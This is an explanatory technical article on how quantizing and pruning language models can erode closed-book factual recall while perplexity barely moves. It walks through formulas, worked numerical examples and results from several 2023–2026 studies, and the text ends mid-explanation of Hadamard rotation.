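# Loss of factual knowledge and truthfulness in compressed language models whose perplexity barely changes

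## What compression changes in a model and what perplexity measures

A language model is a program that predicts text one small piece at a time. Developers compress many of these models before use by storing their numbers less precisely or deleting some of them. They usually judge the result by perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts ordinary text and barely changes under mild compression. Several research groups have nonetheless found that compressed models give wrong answers to factual questions that the originals answered correctly. Other groups have found that compression causes little loss of factual knowledge, or that it harms reasoning and other abilities more.

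A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position in a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every text. Most current models have billions of weights, stored in large matrices and arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes on the results, called activations, which differ from token to token. When someone asks a factual question without supplying a document, the answer has to come from the weights.

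Developers normally store each weight in 16 bits, so a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes. The number of multiplications stays the same (*QTALE*, 2026), but the model can still run faster because the hardware has less data to read from memory. It reads the weights again for each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

Compressing models to 4 bits is common. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports a scan of about 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama, a program for using open models on one's own hardware. In the scan, 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantizations and 16-bit formats made up 19%. The scan did not cover private servers or the large commercial services. Some developers also publish 4-bit weights themselves. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) lists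 OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and a DeepSeek model, all of which keep the more sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. Moonshot applied the rounding while training Kimi K2 Thinking, so the weights could adapt to it. Most studies of lost facts compress models after training, and their results may not carry over to models trained this way.

### Quantization

Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of allowed values. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, spaces those values evenly. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, give a formula for it which, without their option of clipping the largest values, comes to this:

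s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

Here b is the number of bits, max|w| is the largest absolute value in the group, and s is the step, the distance between neighbouring allowed values. With 4 bits the divisor is 7, and the levels run from −7 to 7. If a group contains the weights 0.70, 0.23, 0.04 and −0.31, the largest absolute value is 0.70, so the step is 0.1 and the weights round to 0.7, 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The computer stores the whole numbers 7, 2, 0 and −3, and stores the step once for the group.

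Rounding has moved each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05. An error of that size is small for the largest weight, but it can turn a weight of 0.04 into zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu call the range that rounds to zero the deadzone. Because the largest value sets the step, a single outlier makes the step larger for all its neighbours, so many methods rotate the numbers before rounding to spread outliers out.

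Engineers limit the damage by giving each small group of weights its own step, for example one step per 128 weights. Storing these steps also takes memory. Jokar calculates that NVFP4, a 4-bit format from the chipmaker Nvidia with an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, uses about 4.5 bits per weight. The levels can also be unevenly spaced. *Towards Green AI* (2026) describes one such format, NF4, from the bitsandbytes software library. Its 16 levels follow a bell curve, so they are closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

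More elaborate methods take into account what a layer computes when they round its weights. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) uses approximate second-order information to estimate how fast a layer's error grows as its weights change, and compresses models to 3 or 4 bits per weight in a single pass. AWQ finds the weight channels that are multiplied by the largest activations and rescales them before rounding, so that rounding distorts them less (*Quantize with Confidence?*, 2026).

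The discussion so far concerns weights. Some methods also round the activations, anew for every token, and papers mark the difference with labels such as W4A16 (4-bit weights, 16-bit activations) and W4A4. W4A4 degrades the model more. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compares three versions of a 375-billion-parameter model, all with the same 4-bit weights. The average over three benchmarks showed no meaningful loss with 8-bit or 16-bit activations, and fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations. The developers released the version with 4-bit activations anyway, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips reach their fastest arithmetic only when both weights and activations have 4 bits. The three benchmarks cover instruction following, school mathematics and short programs, so a developer would learn little about recall of facts from their average.

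### Pruning

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes parts of the model. The oldest rule, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. At 50% sparsity, it would keep two of the four weights above, 0.70 and −0.31, and set 0.23 and 0.04 to zero. Setting 0.23 to zero is a larger change than the small error quantization gave it.

Pruning methods differ in which weights they can set to zero. Unstructured pruning can remove any weight, which gives it the most freedom to keep the important ones but leaves an irregular pattern that ordinary hardware cannot easily use to run faster. N:M sparsity keeps N of every M consecutive weights. The common 2:4 pattern keeps two of every four, and some chips can use it to run faster. A 2:4 model and an unstructured model at 50% sparsity have lost the same number of weights, but the 2:4 model may have lost an important weight because three important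 ones were in the same group of four. Layer pruning removes entire layers, relying on the observation that many middle layers change their activations only slightly. Developers typically score the layers for importance and remove the lowest-scoring ones all at once, without retraining.

A small weight can matter a great deal if the number it multiplies is large. Wanda, a method that *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced, therefore scores each weight by two things at once:

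score = |weight| × ‖input‖

The second factor is the norm of the input that the weight multiplies, which is the square root of the sum of the input's squared values over all the tokens in a sample text. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 2, while another weight is 0.1 and its input has a norm of 30. Their scores are 1 and 3, so Wanda would delete the first weight before the second, while magnitude pruning would do the reverse. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), which describes the pruning of a Polish model, notes that Wanda compares scores separately for each output neuron, so every neuron loses the same share of its incoming weights.

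Wanda removes some weights and leaves the rest unchanged. SparseGPT, the method it is usually compared with, also adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to the original. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this calculation as accurate but computationally heavy.

### The compression sample

To get Wanda's input norms, or the statistics that GPTQ, AWQ and SparseGPT use, the developer runs a sample of text called calibration data through the full-precision model and records the activations. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the default in pruning research is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. The total is about 262,000 tokens, roughly the length of two or three novels. Round-to-nearest needs no calibration data, and bitsandbytes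 typically doesn't either.

At low bit widths, a calibration sample can determine whether the quantized model works at all. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested 305 model files from Ollama's official library and found seven that could write almost no working code, all of them low-bit versions of small models. Patodiya rebuilt five from the original weights without a sample. The rebuilt files matched the published ones number for number, so the failures came from the rounding recipe and not from file damage. For one of the models, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, Patodiya repeated the quantization with only one change, adding an importance matrix, which is a table of activation statistics from a sample. At three of the four failing quantization levels, the score rose from 0 to between 76 and 113 of 164 programming tasks. The 1.5-billion-parameter version had worked without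 a sample.

That experiment tested models on code, and the models had failed completely, so it is weak evidence about a 4-bit model that still works but has lost some knowledge. It does show that two models with the same bit width can differ enormously. A result for "3-bit quantization" therefore means little unless we know the method and the sample.

Pruning with a sample may also harm some facts more than others. A few hundred web passages can mention only a small fraction of the facts a large model has stored, and Wanda gives low scores to weights whose input feature stays near zero throughout the sample. How much this harms rare facts is hard to tell from the formula alone, because one weight usually contributes to many facts, and a fact absent from the sample may depend on features that are often active in it. Fu and colleagues changed the sample for a different purpose. After earlier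 work suggested that C4 may not be the best choice for pruning, they added material from a question-answering test to it to see whether a classifier using the pruned model's activations could then better distinguish true statements from false ones.

### Perplexity

To compute perplexity, researchers take a text the model did not write, very often the WikiText-2 collection of Wikipedia articles, and look up the probability the model gave to each token that really came next. Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, write the formula in the standard way. For a text of T tokens:

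perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it) )

The part inside the brackets is the average loss, measured in nats. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to the three tokens of a text, the average loss is 1.386 nats and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been picked at random from four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 1 means perfect prediction.

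Most tokens in running text are easy to predict or depend on grammar, topic and style. The next token only occasionally depends on a particular fact, such as the surname of a minor composer or the year of a treaty. Averaging over all tokens dilutes any change in how well a model predicts these fact-dependent ones.

The following numbers are invented. A test text has 100,000 tokens, and 1% of them, or 1,000, each carry a rare fact. Before compression the model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in every one of those places. After compression a fifth of the facts are gone: in 200 places the probability has dropped to 0.05. Nothing else has changed. Each of the 200 tokens now costs ln(0.5 / 0.05) = ln 10, or about 2.3 nats more than it did. Averaged over the whole text, the loss rises by

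0.01 × 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.0046 nats

and the perplexity by a factor of exp(0.0046), which is less than half a percent. A perplexity of 8.00 becomes 8.04. In a results table that would look like no change at all, although the model has lost one rare fact in five.

Even this small increase in perplexity would be cancelled out if the other 99% of tokens each became just under half a percent more probable (rising from 0.500 to 0.502, for example). These figures depend on the example's assumptions. If facts sat in 5% of the tokens instead of 1%, the same losses would raise perplexity by about 2.3%, which a careful reader of results would notice.

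Perplexity can also rise without changing the model's answers. Suppose compression lowers the probability of every correct token by the same factor, so that 0.50 becomes 0.476. Perplexity rises by 5%, more than ten times the rise in the first case. But if each correct token was comfortably the most probable before compression, it still is, and the model answers every question as it did before. This is possible because perplexity depends on how probable the correct tokens are, while a question-answering test depends only on which answer is most probable.

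A developer cannot tell from the size of a small rise in perplexity alone how many facts a model has lost. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is especially true of compressed models. A compressed model shares its training and design with the original, so the differences that matter between them are slight, and perplexity was already a doubtful guide to the larger differences between unrelated models. Sathyanarayanan and Xu say that common patterns dominate running text, which makes perplexity insensitive to the loss of rarely mentioned facts.

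Perplexity is still useful for catching outright failure, and measuring it takes little compute and no answer key. It identified all five broken files that Patodiya measured, with values many times those of the 16-bit versions. It is less reliable for detecting damage from mild compression, which is the kind most people use.

### Knowledge, truthfulness, hallucination and calibration

Studies of compression often slide between several words for "getting facts wrong", and the words refer to different measurements.

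Here, a model's knowledge means what it can answer correctly from its weights. Researchers test it with closed-book questions, which provide no supporting text. If the full-precision model answers "George Eliot" when asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, and the compressed model answers "Charlotte Brontë", the compressed model has lost a fact. Wu and colleagues count these losses individually and also compute retention, the compressed model's accuracy divided by the original's. Retention can hide losses because newly correct answers offset them, even though those answers don't help someone who relied on a lost fact. If the original answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the compressed model answers 45, retention is 90% whether the compressed model lost five facts or lost twelve and gained seven.

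A model is truthful if it doesn't assert false things. A compressed model that answers "I don't know" to the *Middlemarch* question is truthful, even though it has shown no knowledge. A model can also hold the correct answer in its weights and still repeat a popular misconception, which is the failure that the TruthfulQA benchmark targets. A model that declined every question would be perfectly truthful but useless. So when a truthfulness score rises after compression, the first thing to check is whether the model has just become less willing or less able to answer.

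Hallucination means producing a fluent statement that is false, or one that a supplied source does not support. A true statement can therefore be a hallucination. If a summary of a news article adds the correct population of a city, but the article doesn't mention it, most tests of summaries would count the addition as a hallucination. Researchers use the term loosely. Jaiswal and colleagues include irrelevant responses as well as wrong facts. Fu and colleagues reserve the term for fluent responses that follow the instruction but are untrue, and they treat "hallucination detection" and "lie detection" as the same task. Their detector is a truth probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations to sort true statements from false ones. Because the probe tests the activations and not the model's answers, it could in principle stay accurate while the answers get worse.

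Confidence calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. (It is unrelated to calibration data, the text used to guide compression.) Researchers can ask a model how sure it is or compute its confidence from its probabilities. Wu and colleagues compute it by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's n tokens and taking the nth root to correct for length. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 gets a confidence of √0.36, or 0.6. To judge calibration, they sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. This average is the expected calibration error. It is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every bin, so that, for instance, answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time.

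A model can lose facts during compression and still become better calibrated. For example, suppose a model is right 50% of the time with an average confidence of 80%. If all its answers fall in a single bin, its calibration error is 30 points. After compression it is right only 35% of the time, but its average confidence has fallen to 40%, so the error is only 5 points. Calibration is also measured over many answers, so an acceptable average can hide a group of questions on which the model is confidently wrong. The newly lost facts might be such a group, so Wu and colleagues measure confidence on them separately.

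### Free recall and multiple choice

Even when a study tests only knowledge, the question format affects how large the loss appears. In free recall, the model must produce the answer, so the right answer has to score higher than every other string of tokens the model might write. In a multiple-choice test, it only has to score higher than the other options, usually three.

Suppose compression lowers the probability of the right answer to a factual question from 0.5 to 0.05, and some wrong answer now has a probability of 0.3. In free recall, the model gives the wrong answer and the fact counts as lost. In a multiple-choice test with four options that don't include that wrong answer, the right answer may still rank first if each of the other three options has a probability of 0.01 or less, and the fact then counts as kept. Both results are correct, because the model's memory of the fact has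 weakened so that it can still recognize the answer but no longer produce it unaided.

Jaiswal and colleagues found that accuracy fell less abruptly under pruning on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, than on trivia questions that required the model to write out the answer. They attribute the difference to selecting an answer being easier than generating one. The comparison is suggestive, but MMLU tests problem-solving as well as stored facts, so the difference can't be attributed to format alone. Guessing among four options is also right a quarter of the time, so a raw multiple-choice score needs a correction for guessing before its percentage loss is compared with that of a recall test.

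Free-recall tests can overstate the loss of knowledge. Many studies score answers by exact match, so if the answer key has "George Eliot" and a model starts writing "the novelist George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Ann Evans" after compression, its answer is marked wrong. A looser rule that accepts any response containing the key would count that answer as correct, but it would also accept a response that gives the right name among several wrong ones. Multiple choice avoids this problem, but the model usually has to reply with a letter, and compression might impair its ability to match letters to options without affecting its knowledge of the fact.

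## Pruned models that forgot trivia but could still use text they were given

In the last three months of 2023, three groups of researchers published tests of how much factual knowledge compressed models retained. Until then, papers on new compression methods had relied mostly on perplexity, and several claimed that developers could delete half of a model's weights, or store each one in 3 or 4 bits, with almost no loss of performance. Two of the three groups asked pruned models trivia questions and found that accuracy fell well before half the weights were gone. When they added a text containing the answer to the prompt, the models could be pruned much more heavily before accuracy fell.

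### Trivia questions in LLM-KICK

Jaiswal and colleagues assembled existing datasets into LLM-KICK, a benchmark for compressed models. They ran it on Vicuna, a family of chatbots that other researchers had made by training Meta's LLaMA models further on conversations shared by users. They pruned the models by magnitude, with Wanda and with SparseGPT, and quantized them with GPTQ. They used each method's usual settings and did no retraining.

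A compressed model counted as "matching" on a task if its score stayed within 5% of the full-precision model's. If the original answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a matching model has to answer at least 57 correctly. This standard is lenient compared with earlier pruning studies, which often allowed a loss of at most 1%.

Jaiswal and colleagues report that pruning Vicuna models with 7, 13 and 33 billion weights did not significantly change their perplexity up to a sparsity of 45–60%. Even magnitude pruning did as well as the newer methods up to about 30% sparsity.

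The trivia questions came from FreebaseQA, a dataset that pairs questions from quiz websites with entries in Freebase, a large database of facts. One question is which Shakespeare play inspired the film *10 Things I Hate About You*. The model had to write the answer itself. Several pruning methods stayed within the 5% tolerance up to a sparsity of 20–25%. None did at 30–35%, and at higher sparsities accuracy collapsed. N:M pruning lost at least half of the original accuracy. GPTQ did better than pruning, but even at 8 bits it lost 8–10%.

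Accuracy fell less abruptly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Pruned models stayed within tolerance up to 20–40% sparsity, depending on the method and the model, though N:M pruning failed there too. The 8-bit version of Vicuna-7B and the 4-bit version of Vicuna-13B matched the originals. Scores fell further in the humanities and social sciences than in science and mathematics. This may be because history and law questions depend more on stored facts, but Jaiswal and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and their conference slides suggest a bias in the data as another possibility.

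Some of the loss on trivia may come from the format of the answers rather than from missing facts. The FreebaseQA prompt contained no sample answer to show the model the expected format. In a separate test of open-ended conversation, Jaiswal and colleagues found that compressed models repeated themselves more and used fewer distinct tokens. Such changes in style are more likely to matter at high sparsity than at 30%.

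### The same models with documents in the prompt

Jaiswal and colleagues tested whether pruned models could make up for lost knowledge by using supplied documents. They used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with about six supporting documents each, and ran the questions with and without documents in the prompt. One example question was about the man behind The Chipmunks. Without a document, the model's answer was "David Sarge", described as the founder of a virtual real-estate company. When the prompt included a film page about a songwriter called Dave Seville, the answer was Dave Seville.

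When given documents, Vicuna-7B stayed within tolerance up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna-13B up to about 50%. On FreebaseQA, which includes many questions from TriviaQA, the limit had been 20–25%. When quantized, Vicuna-7B matched its uncompressed version at 8 bits, and Vicuna-13B did so at 4 bits.

N:M pruning is the kind that lets some chips run models faster, but models pruned this way failed even when given the documents. Most of the pruned models that could still use the documents would therefore have saved their users little time.

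Summarizing a news story also relies on text in the prompt. Jaiswal and colleagues had compressed models summarize 100 stories in each of three length bands, and GPT-4 rated the summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. All the compressed models did well except those with 2:4 sparsity, though scores dropped more sharply on long stories. In the conversation test, which required the models' own knowledge, pruned models stayed within tolerance only up to about 25% sparsity, close to the limit for trivia.

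### Separating recall from reading

A correct answer to a question with a document attached doesn't prove that the model used the document, because it may have known the answer already. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, addressed this with a series of tasks that depend less and less on stored facts. Mainly using SparseGPT, they pruned two LLaMA models and two from OPT, an older Meta family, with between 13 and 33 billion weights each.

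The series begins with closed-book questions from the TriviaQA and WebQuestions datasets. The next questions come with evidence that contains the true answer. For example, if the question is who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, the evidence names Jack Higgins. A model can answer these questions either by reading the evidence or by remembering the fact.

The third kind of task, which Jin and colleagues call an overriding task, removes that ambiguity by supplying false evidence. The prompt might name a different author, and the model scores only if it gives that name, so answering "Jack Higgins" from memory is wrong.

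The last tasks involve no facts about the world. The prompt lists 32 examples, each with four whole numbers between −10 and 10 and a label, such as 1 or −1, assigned by a hidden rule. The model then has to label a 33rd set of numbers. In the simplest version, the rule is a linear classifier, which checks whether a weighted sum of the four numbers is above or below a threshold. In the others, it is a small neural network or a decision tree. Picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, a term Jin and colleagues also use for reading answers from a supplied text.

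They scored answers by exact match, and each prompt included one sample question with its answer to show the expected format. The table gives the highest sparsity at which average accuracy stayed within 5% of the full-precision models' accuracy. It includes two checks, one with Wanda in place of SparseGPT and one with Pythia-12B, a model from a third family. Blank cells mark combinations without a reported limit.

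| Task | SparseGPT, OPT and LLaMA | Wanda, OPT and LLaMA | SparseGPT, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | 40% | | |
| TriviaQA with true evidence | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Natural Questions with true evidence | 60% | | |
| Questions with false evidence | 70% | | |
| Linear classifier | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Small neural network | 60% | | |
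| Decision tree | 70% | | |

In every column, recall falls outside the tolerance at a lower sparsity than the use of text in the prompt does. The size of the gap is less certain. Jin and colleagues report that cuts of more than 30% damage recall, while cuts of 60–70% largely spare the use of text in the prompt. The 60–70% figure depends on SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights after pruning. With Wanda, the limit for TriviaQA rises by only ten percentage points when the prompt includes evidence. Sparsity increases in steps of ten percentage points, so a limit of 30% means that accuracy fell outside the tolerance somewhere between 30% and 40%.

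These limits mark only where the damage starts. A model just past its limit has lost slightly more than 5% of its accuracy, so on TriviaQA it would still have most of its trivia knowledge.

The 70% limit for false evidence is hard to interpret because forgetting makes that task easier. A model that has lost what it stored about Jack Higgins has no answer of its own to conflict with the false text. One of the pruned OPT models scored 9.7% higher than its full-precision version. Jin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pruning may make a model rely more on its prompt. Either way, the result shows that the pruned models could still copy an answer from a text, but not that their reading was undamaged, since weaker memory may have offset some loss of reading ability.

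The 5% tolerance allows a larger loss of ability on the labelling tasks than on trivia. The linear task has two labels, so guessing is right half the time, and the scores plotted for LLaMA-13B reach no more than about 70%. If a model's score falls by 5%, from 66% to 62.7%, it loses about a fifth of its 16-point margin over guessing but still counts as intact. Guessing almost never works on trivia, so a 5% drop in score there means about a 5% loss of ability.

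Jin and colleagues checked whether the labelling tasks were too easy by doubling the length of each example to eight numbers. This made the task harder, but the pruned models still stayed within tolerance at 80% sparsity. With 16 numbers, even the full-precision models were close to guessing, so that version couldn't show whether pruning hurt performance.

### How much perplexity moved

Jin and colleagues also published their pruned models' perplexities on a sample of C4, so readers can check how flat perplexity stayed as recall got worse.

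| Sparsity | OPT-13B | OPT-30B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.5 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| 30% | 11.6 | 11.0 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| 40% | 11.9 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 12.4 | 11.4 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 60% | 13.7 | 12.2 | 10.0 | 8.5 |

Closed-book TriviaQA performance was last within tolerance at 30% sparsity, when perplexity had risen by 1–3%. At 40%, average recall had fallen too far, and perplexity had risen by 2–3% in the OPT models and about 8% in the LLaMA models. Applying the same 5% tolerance to perplexity would have meant rejecting both LLaMA models at that step but accepting both OPT models, so the warning from perplexity would have come too late for OPT.

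The table also suggests that perplexity in LLM-KICK was less flat at high sparsity than it looked. Vicuna-13B is descended from LLaMA-13B, whose perplexity was already 18% higher at 50% sparsity. Jaiswal and colleagues compared the newer pruning methods with magnitude pruning, which raises perplexity so much at high sparsity that an 18% increase looks marginal in comparison. Their central finding doesn't depend on this, because trivia accuracy fell outside the tolerance at around 25–30% sparsity, where perplexity had hardly changed.

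At higher sparsities, perplexity can instead overstate the damage. At 60% sparsity, LLaMA-13B's perplexity was 50% higher than the original model's, but its average accuracy on the linear task was still within 5% of the original. Someone who needed a model only to apply patterns from its prompt might have rejected this one unnecessarily because of its perplexity.

### Smaller models trained from scratch

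Pruning might harm recall only because current methods remove the wrong weights. To test whether size itself matters, Jin and colleagues compared OPT models that Meta had trained separately at different sizes on the same amount of text. These models were unpruned, so a bad choice of weights to remove could not explain the differences between them.

Smaller models showed a similar pattern. Closed-book accuracy fell by more than 5% on both question sets between the 30-billion-weight model and the 13-billion-weight one. When the prompt contained the evidence, a model with 6.7 billion weights was still within 5% of the largest. Size made almost no difference on the labelling tasks. In the 2024 version of the paper, Jin and colleagues report that the models with 30 billion and 1.3 billion weights differed by 1.8% on the linear task and by less on the other two.

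The paper's summary gives 30% as the reduction in size at which recall suffers, both for pruned models and for smaller models trained separately. That figure comes from pruning alone. The evidence from the separately trained OPT models is coarser, because the next size below 30 billion weights is 13 billion, a cut of 57%.

Jin and colleagues conjecture that a model needs more weights the more unrelated facts it stores, while a small set of weights can handle many different in-context tasks. Knowing who wrote one novel doesn't help with the author of another, so each fact takes up some capacity of its own, but a procedure for finding an answer in a passage works for any passage. If this is right, better pruning methods can delay the loss of facts but can't prevent it, because a small enough model has too few weights to store them all.

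Removing 30% of the weights reduced average recall by less than 5%, which doesn't fit a simple version of the conjecture. If the original models had had no spare capacity and every weight had stored an equal share of the facts, about 30% of the facts would have been lost. Either the models had spare capacity or SparseGPT found weights that stored little. Meta trained the two LLaMA models on 42 to 77 tokens per weight and the two OPT models on only about 5 to 14, so the LLaMA models probably had less spare capacity. Their perplexity did rise faster under pruning, as one would then expect, although the two families also differ in other ways.

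In LLM-KICK, Jaiswal and colleagues pruned Vicuna-13B by 46%, which left it with as many non-zero weights as Vicuna-7B, and tested both models on MMLU. Vicuna-7B scored 46.7%. The pruned model did about as well with SparseGPT (46.3%) and Wanda (45.3%), but much worse with magnitude pruning (31.7%). These results are compatible with a limit set by the number of weights, but MMLU scores are weak evidence about factual knowledge in particular.

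A model trained at a small size may never have learned a fact, whereas a pruned model once had it and might still contain traces of it, a difference these scores can't measure.

### BERT, Vicuna and the damage from 8-bit rounding

*The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023), the third study, covered a wider range of models and used simpler compression methods. The researchers wanted to measure the knowledge stored in a model's weights, which they call parametric knowledge. Their most direct test was LAMA, a set of sentences that are each missing one word, such as "Florence" in a sentence about where the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born. They gave it to BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, and to several related models. The largest part of LAMA that tests facts is T-REx, with 34,000 sentences.

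LAMA doesn't suit chatbots, so Namburi and colleagues tested Vicuna-7B and a similar model, WizardLM-7B, on three other datasets. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, some of which require factual knowledge. PIQA and Winogrande test common sense with questions that have two possible answers. These tests measure recall much less directly than trivia questions do.

Under magnitude pruning, accuracy declined very little up to a sparsity of 30% and fell rapidly beyond 50%, which roughly agrees with the other two studies. Namburi and colleagues also quantized to 8 bits and got far worse results than that bit width would suggest. The table shows accuracy in percent when they quantized only the attention layers, only the feed-forward layers, or the whole model. Attention layers combine information from different positions in the text, while feed-forward layers process each position separately.

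| Model and test | Full precision | Attention in 8 bits | Feed-forward in 8 bits | Whole model in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, T-REx | 30.3 | 29.9 | 16.6 | 11.5 |
| BERT-large, T-REx | 30.5 | 30.5 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large, BoolQ | 86.5 | 86.2 | 81.7 | 80.3 |
| Vicuna-7B, BoolQ | 76.6 | 76.5 | 54.4 | 52.1 |
| WizardLM-7B, BoolQ | 78.4 | 78.4 | 60.0 | 60.7 |

BERT-large kept only a seventh of its accuracy on T-REx. Vicuna-7B fell to 52.1% on BoolQ, which is little better than random guessing and below the 62.1% that a program would score by always giving the more common answer. We can't tell from this score whether the model has lost the facts or the ability to answer questions at all.

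The attention column suggests that 8-bit rounding isn't harmful in itself, since quantizing the attention layers, which hold about a third of Vicuna's weights, lowered the score by a tenth of a point. Namburi and colleagues used a method that also rounds the activations, so a few very large activations in the feed-forward layers could explain the collapse. They didn't test this, but they note that more specialized methods may behave differently.

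For this reason their figures don't support the 8–10% loss on trivia that Jaiswal and colleagues measured with GPTQ, which rounds only the weights. That loss is hard to explain, because 8-bit values run from −127 to 127, in steps 18 times finer than with 4 bits. In the same study, 8-bit models matched the originals on MMLU and on questions with documents. The loss is also hard to reconcile with later results on newer models. *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025) reports that quantization generally harms recall, but that using fewer bits doesn't always make it worse and that recall occasionally improves. A fault in the 2023 software or in the scoring of answers could have caused a drop this large. Until someone repeats the experiment, the loss is weak evidence that 8-bit models forget.

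Namburi and colleagues and Jin and colleagues both found that pruning feed-forward layers hurt factual recall more than pruning attention layers. When Jin and colleagues pruned 60% of LLaMA-13B's feed-forward weights, accuracy on TriviaQA fell 14% further than when they pruned 60% of its attention weights. On the linear task, the two kinds of layer seemed equally important. Namburi and colleagues found that BERT and its relatives lost more on LAMA when the feed-forward layers were pruned. They found the reverse with Vicuna and WizardLM, but they tested those models on yes-or-no questions and common sense. Part of the effect is due to size, since feed-forward layers hold twice as many weights as attention layers in Vicuna and three times as many in BERT-base, so pruning the same percentage removes more.

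When Namburi and colleagues pruned 20% of the final layer in Vicuna and WizardLM, accuracy dropped almost to the level expected from always giving the more common answer. This layer holds only 2% of the weights. They take the drop as a sign that final layers store a great deal of knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the final layer turns the model's activations into scores for each possible next token, so damage there would spoil every answer, including those based on facts stored elsewhere.

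### The 97% figure

Later papers have overstated LLM-KICK's results. Kodathala and Vunnam (2026) write in *LLMs can Compress LLMs* that N:M pruning in LLM-KICK lost over 97% of accuracy on knowledge-intensive tasks, at sparsities of only 25–30% and with a negligible rise in perplexity. Jaiswal and colleagues reported a loss of 50% or more in both the LLM-KICK paper and their slides. The sparsity can't be right either, because the slides list the tested patterns as 1:2, 2:4 and 4:8, each of which sets half the weights to zero. Jaiswal and colleagues' abstract gives 25–30% as the sparsity at which pruning methods in general start to do significant damage.

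Kodathala and Vunnam's own experiments do include a 97% loss. When they applied 4:8 magnitude pruning to Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, its accuracy on FreebaseQA fell from 50.6% to 1.3% and its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 9.7 to 60.7. With the 2:4 pattern, accuracy fell to 0.2% and perplexity rose to 103. Both pruned models had plainly broken down, and a perplexity check would have detected this.

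Kodathala and Vunnam also tried a gentler approach, in which a Google Gemini model chose the layers to prune step by step and undid any step that raised perplexity by more than 15%. At 43% sparsity, Qwen3-8B kept half of its accuracy on FreebaseQA, scoring 25.2%. Its MMLU score fell from 77.4% to 56.7%, so it kept about 60% of its accuracy after a correction for guessing. Factual recall again declined more than exam performance, but by a modest margin, and some other studies from 2026 find that knowledge holds up better than reasoning. Perplexity roughly doubled, to 19.1. The smaller Qwen3-4B did much worse under the same procedure. Its accuracy on FreebaseQA dropped from 32.4% to 2.1%, and its perplexity nearly tripled.

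## Four-bit activations and the knowledge loss that perplexity understates

The 2023 experiments on recall mostly involved removing weights. A model can also lose facts when its weights are unchanged but its activations, the numbers it computes while reading a question, are rounded. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded activations to 4 bits in four small models and measured both perplexity and closed-book accuracy. They conclude that perplexity ranks quantization settings correctly but understates the damage each one does. Their evidence for the ranking is good, but their claim about the size of the damage depends partly on how one compares changes in perplexity and accuracy, which have different units.

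### Outliers and the deadzone

For each token, a layer receives several thousand activations, most of them small and a few very large. The quantizer uses a single step size for all of a token's activations. As with 4-bit weights, the step is a seventh of the largest absolute value, but here it is multiplied by a clipping ratio α of at most 1. A ratio below 1 makes the step finer but clips the largest activations to the highest allowed level. Activations smaller than half a step fall in the deadzone and become zero.

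Outliers make the deadzone wide. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measure them with the crest factor, which is the largest activation in a list divided by the list's typical size (its root mean square). In Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, the worst outliers enter the last matrix of each feed-forward layer, where the crest factor averages 27. With α at 1, the step there is almost four times the typical size, so every activation smaller than about twice the typical size becomes zero.

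Across the models, 93–98% of the activations entering these matrices fell in the deadzone. Though individually small, they accounted for 19–31% of the list's energy (the sum of its squared values), so rounding deleted a substantial part of what the model had computed. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized every layer's input this way, perplexity rose from about 7 to 142 in Llama-3.2-3B and from about 9 to 35,162 in Qwen3-1.7B, leaving both models unusable.

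### How rotation spreads an outlier

Developers can avoid this collapse by mixing the activations before rounding them. Suppose a list contains only four numbers: 7, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.4. With α at 1, the step is 1 and the list rounds to 7, 0, 0 and 0, so only the outlier is left. A Hadamard rotation replaces the four numbers with four sums, each of which uses all of them with a different pattern of plus and minus signs:

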